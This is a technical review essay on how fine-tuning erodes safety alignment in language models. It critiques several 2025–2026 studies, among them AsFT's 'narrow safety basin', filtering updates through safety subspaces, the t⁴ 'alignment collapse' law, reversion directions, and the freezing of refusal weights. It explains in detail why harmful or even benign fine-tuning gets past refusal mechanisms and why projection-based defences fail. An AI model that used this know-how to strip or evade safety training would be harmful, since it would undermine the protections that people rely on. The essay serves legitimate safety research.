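In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of its base model. They moved three models along this direction and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and recorded how far each model could move before it became unsafe.

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
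|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The harmful direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that moving the weights perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly breaks safety, and they call the safe region a "narrow safety basin".

This conclusion is too broad. In a model with billions of weights, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction. If all of them were dangerous, small random changes would break safety, but the earlier work that AsFT builds on found that models tolerate such changes. The table compares the alignment direction with one perpendicular direction, which the researchers obtained by training on harmful answers.

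Their cosines are also hard to interpret. The average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. They take this as a sign that harmful updates are unusually perpendicular to the alignment direction. But a random direction in 7 billion dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.00001. A cosine of 0.0085 would be typical of vectors with roughly ten thousand entries, so the random figure may be an average over small pieces of the model.

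AsFT adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖, where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

Here d is the alignment direction and C projects onto it, so the penalty discourages movement in any other direction. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news on data containing 0% to 20% harmful examples. AsFT reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, while accuracy on the news task rose from 83.3% to 83.8%. With 20% harmful data, the unsafe share fell from 46.8% to 6.0%.

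The penalty may work mainly by limiting magnitude. If d is a single direction and an update has a cosine of 0.0006 with it, the penalty applies to all but 0.00004% of the update's squared length, so it is almost the same as a penalty on the length of the whole update. (If d is a square matrix of full rank, the published formula makes C the identity and the penalty zero.) Yang and colleagues also tried penalising movement along d, which did not reduce unsafe answers. That test cannot separate direction from magnitude either, because the updates had almost no length along d.

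A plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖ would be a better control. One of the baselines, Lisa, limits how far the weights drift and left 14.5% of answers unsafe. But it also differs from AsFT in other ways. The best evidence that direction matters comes from a variant of AsFT that finds the harmful direction from harmful data and steers training away from it. This variant reduced unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% without hurting accuracy, while ordinary AsFT reduced them to 3.2% in the same setting.

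### Filtering updates through the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the directions that alignment training uses are specific to safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and decomposed the difference into singular directions. If the columns of U are the leading k output directions, P = UUᵀ projects onto the space they span.

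The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then replaced each update ΔW with PΔW, which keeps only the part along the alignment directions. If these directions were specific to safety, the filtered updates should retain much of the harm from the harmful training but little of the skill from the mathematics training.

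There were two controls. One used k singular directions drawn at random from the same alignment difference, and the other used the leading k directions of a random matrix. To compare the sizes of the filtered updates, Ponkshe and colleagues calculated the energy-kept ratio:

‖PΔW‖²/‖ΔW‖²

This ratio grew in proportion to k and was about the same for all three sets of directions and both kinds of training, so harmful updates do not concentrate in the alignment directions. The similar ratios also make the comparison fair, because the filtered updates are about equally long. Any half of the directions keeps about half of an update's squared length, or about 71% of its length.

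The table shows the results with half of the directions. Mathematics scores are percentages. Harmfulness is the average grade, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave the models' answers to AdvBench's harmful requests.

| Model and measure | Aligned model | Full update | Leading alignment directions | Random alignment directions | Directions of a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 47 | 61 | 55 | 53 | 53 |
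| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, mathematics | 61 | 72 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, mathematics | 74 | 81 | 76 | 74 | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, mathematics | 13 | 36 | 25 | 23 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
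| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 20 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama-2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 |

In every model, the leading alignment directions preserved more of the effect than random directions did, for both kinds of training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that constraining updates to these directions "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature". "Magnitude" here means the size of the change in behaviour, not the length of the weight change. Moving the weights along these directions has a larger effect for the same length of change, and the training data determine whether that effect is good or bad.

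The results support this conclusion, but the leading directions' advantage over random ones is not always equally large for mathematics and harmfulness. In Llama-2 7B, the leading directions kept 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for random directions. They kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21–25%. The advantage was also larger for harmfulness in the two smaller Qwen models, but about the same for both in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.2 1B. The leading directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, though this is uncertain because the gains in mathematics are small and rounded to a whole point.

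### Training data with 20% harmful examples

A defender usually faces a single update that mixes useful and harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues produced such updates by training on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. They then removed the leading alignment directions from each update, using I − P instead of P. This filtered the updates less well than removing random directions, because mathematics scores fell faster while harmfulness fell at a similar rate.

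The paper's tables for this experiment are labelled as keeping the leading directions rather than removing them, and the scores fit that label. The scores show no selective effect either. In Llama-2 7B, the full update raised the mathematics score from 20% to 30% and the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the directions, all three versions scored 25% or 26% in mathematics and 2.09 to 2.15 for harmfulness.

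In this model, even the random filters kept about half of the gain and less than a third of the harm. Keeping a random half of the directions roughly halves an update's first-order effects, so it resembles averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The pattern is less consistent in the other models.

On the two smaller Qwen models, the researchers checked that filtering had not damaged the model or made it refuse everything. General knowledge scores stayed level, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. Filtering one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model also failed to separate safety from learning.

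### Which updates overlap?

Safety might still have its own directions somewhere outside the leading part of the alignment difference. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for them by comparing pairs of updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main output directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, the overlap is:

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random sets in d dimensions would have an average overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d.

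Alignment training and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if safety had its own directions, both updates should contain them. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. The overlap between the harmful and alignment updates was not the highest in any layer of any model.

Similar training could explain part of this. The harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much larger training run.

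Ponkshe and colleagues also did their own safety training on base models, using safe answers, which removes much of that difference. The resulting safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update. But this training reduced Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. The model had barely learned to refuse, so its update is a weak test of whether safety has its own directions. A version of Llama-3.2 1B trained with DPO on safety preferences gave the same overall pattern.

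The projections and overlaps also compare only output directions. Suppose two rank-one changes, uvᵀ and uwᵀ, write to the same output direction u, but harmful requests activate v and mathematics problems activate w. Their overlap is 1, and no projection on the output side can separate them, even though they affect different inputs. The experiments are strong evidence that safety cannot be separated by output direction, but they do not show whether it has its own pairs of input and output directions.

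### How an update can curve into sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal, even though a random update would almost entirely miss a small set of sensitive directions. If 100 directions mattered in a model with 3 billion weights, about 0.000003% of a random update's squared length would lie along them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that an update can start perpendicular to the sensitive directions and still curve into them.

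They assume that the aligned model minimizes the refusal loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero at the start. A small weight change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move. They also assume that F is large in only a few directions, and P is the projection onto those directions.

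Fine-tuning follows the gradient g of its own loss. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, training for a time t moves the weights by:

δ(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + …

If g is perpendicular to the sensitive directions (Pg = 0), the −tg term does no damage. But Hg can still have a component along those directions. If it does (PHg ≠ 0), the weights move along them by a distance proportional to t². The damage is proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴.

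A model with two weights shows the effect. Weight a controls the new skill and weight s controls safety, and both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a + a·s, and the safety loss is 50s². The gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start is (−1, 0), so training at first moves only a. Once a is positive, the a·s term pushes s below zero, which raises the safety loss.

| Training time | a | s | Angle from the starting direction | Safety loss |
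|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.005 | 2.9° | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.020 | 5.7° | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | −0.081 | 11.2° | 0.329 |

Each doubling of the training time t multiplies the safety loss by about 16. If the gradient had pointed partly along s from the start, the loss would initially have grown as t², quadrupling with each doubling.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under these conditions, which include the crucial assumption that PHg is not zero. They did not measure PHg because computing it for a large model would take too much compute, so their experiments do not test the t⁴ law.

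They measured an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, with each weight change written as one long vector and compressed by a random projection. The score can only be computed from the finished update, so it cannot predict the damage before training. It also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score may reflect the update's length as much as its direction. After full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that made models less safe, with one exception among the seven. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harmfulness.

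The harmfulness grades also vary too much between models to support a simple rule. Training with LoRA on 100 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's grade from 1.24 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, but the same training only moved Llama-3.2-3B's from 1.11 to 1.10. Either PHg was close to zero in Llama or training stopped before the damage became visible.

This drift defeats a defence that checks only the initial direction. Springer and colleagues say it defeats defences that project updates away from the sensitive directions, but the weights cannot drift into those directions if the defence removes the sensitive component from every step. In the two-weight model, s would stay at zero. Such a defence could still fail if the sensitive directions turned during training, though the paper treats that turning as a smaller correction.

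*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment lowers a model's safety-related curvature relative to a baseline model, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates it again in the late feed-forward layers. This is compatible with Springer and colleagues' account if the aligned model's curvature is low overall but still unevenly spread. But the two accounts disagree about when the danger arises, because Springer and colleagues hold that the sharp directions exist before fine-tuning, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* holds that fine-tuning creates much of the sharpness.

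Sudden collapses can occur without curvature. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that accounts based on gradient directions do not explain how a weight change alters output probabilities. In their equations, the rate of change contains a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer is aligned. This factor is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. All else equal, refusal would erode slowly at first and about 25 times faster by p = 0.5, so an abrupt failure is not by itself evidence for the t⁴ law.

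### A direction that leads back

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it learned in its long early training. Safety training comes later and moves the model only a short way from that behaviour, so further training on harmless data can partly undo it. Poppi and Lukas used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" and measured how far fine-tuning moved the model along it.

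This direction is in the model's activations, not its weights. After one training step, the change in the activations had a cosine of 0.429 with the reversion direction, and by step 20 it had risen to 0.647. The share of the change's squared length along that direction therefore grew from about 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for directions drawn uniformly at random.

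That baseline is easy to beat, because activations and other vectors inside language models often share common directions. Poppi and Lukas got better evidence by intervening. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, the cosine after 100 steps was −0.211 instead of 0.648, and harmfulness fell from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss of performance on the new task. The negative cosine means the blocked model moved slightly in the opposite direction, so some of the benefit may come from pushing it away from its earlier behaviour.

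Poppi and Lukas claim only that the reversion direction helps cause early losses of safety in their experiments and that blocking it can partly control those losses. They do not claim to have found the unique safety direction, or to have directly observed the early behaviour that they think pulls the model back. Other causes may account for the remaining 8.5%.

The rising cosine resembles the curving path that Springer and colleagues describe, but it does not test their theory. The theory concerns weight updates that start almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, whereas here the activations already moved substantially along the reversion direction at the first step.

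### Repair that takes curvature into account

A repair can restore safety without a direction that affects only safety, as long as it finds one with a good trade-off between safety and task performance. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) uses second-order optimisation to raise a fine-tuned model's loss on harmful answers while preserving its performance on the new task. It also uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in emphasis on some training examples would alter the trained model.

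Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and let H be the curvature matrix of the task loss. In the usual second-order calculation, the weight change that raises the harmful loss most for a given amount of damage to the task is proportional to H⁻¹g. This calculation resembles the one behind ROME's edits.

For example, let g = (1, 1), and let the task loss have curvature 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A step along g that raises the harmful loss by 0.1 is (0.05, 0.05), which raises the task loss by 0.126. The curvature-aware step that raises the harmful loss by the same amount is about (0.001, 0.099), which raises the task loss by only 0.005. Both axes are equally useful for safety, so the curvature-aware step moves mostly along the second, where movement raises the task loss less.

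Bach and colleagues report that their method reduces harmful responses in several model families while maintaining or improving task performance. The method is also meant to avoid fully restoring the original model. Its success would not contradict the findings of Ponkshe and colleagues, who tested directions taken from the alignment difference without accounting for the curvature of the task to be preserved.

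### Useful directions and exclusive ones

The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because they test different directions for different properties. Wei and colleagues removed parts of an existing weight matrix after comparing its outputs on refusals and ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues filtered later updates through the main directions of alignment training, which also teaches a model to follow instructions. The main directions were not exclusive to safety in either study, and Wei and colleagues found exclusive ones only after removing the overlap with ordinary answers.

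Finding a direction that changes refusal but none of the other behaviours under test is also easier than it sounds. To first order, one exists whenever the gradient for refusal is not a linear combination of the gradients for the other behaviours, which is almost always the case with billions of weights and six tests. The same direction might fail a seventh test, so calling it exclusive to refusal means little unless a broad range of behaviours has been tested.

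Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction. *RefusalGuard* found that updates from ten harmful examples were not perpendicular to the directions involved in refusal, and that they changed those directions. Both findings can be correct because the alignment direction is a difference between whole models, while the refusal directions come from activations. Similarly, the weight changes uvᵀ and uwᵀ are perpendicular if v and w are, even though both changes have the same output direction, u.

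The refusal direction is the clearest example of a direction that is useful but has not been shown to be exclusive to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that it gives strong control over refusal in a particular model, but they reject the further assumption that safety has a fixed set of directions that serve no other purpose and stay in place during fine-tuning. Defences that compute safety directions once and use them throughout training depend on that assumption.

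However, protecting the weights that matter most for refusal does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests it then answered.

| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
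|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing the weights that produce refusals helped against very short fine-tuning, but it made almost no difference after 100 examples, even with two thirds of the model's weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. If they are right, a defence must also limit what the remaining weights can learn.
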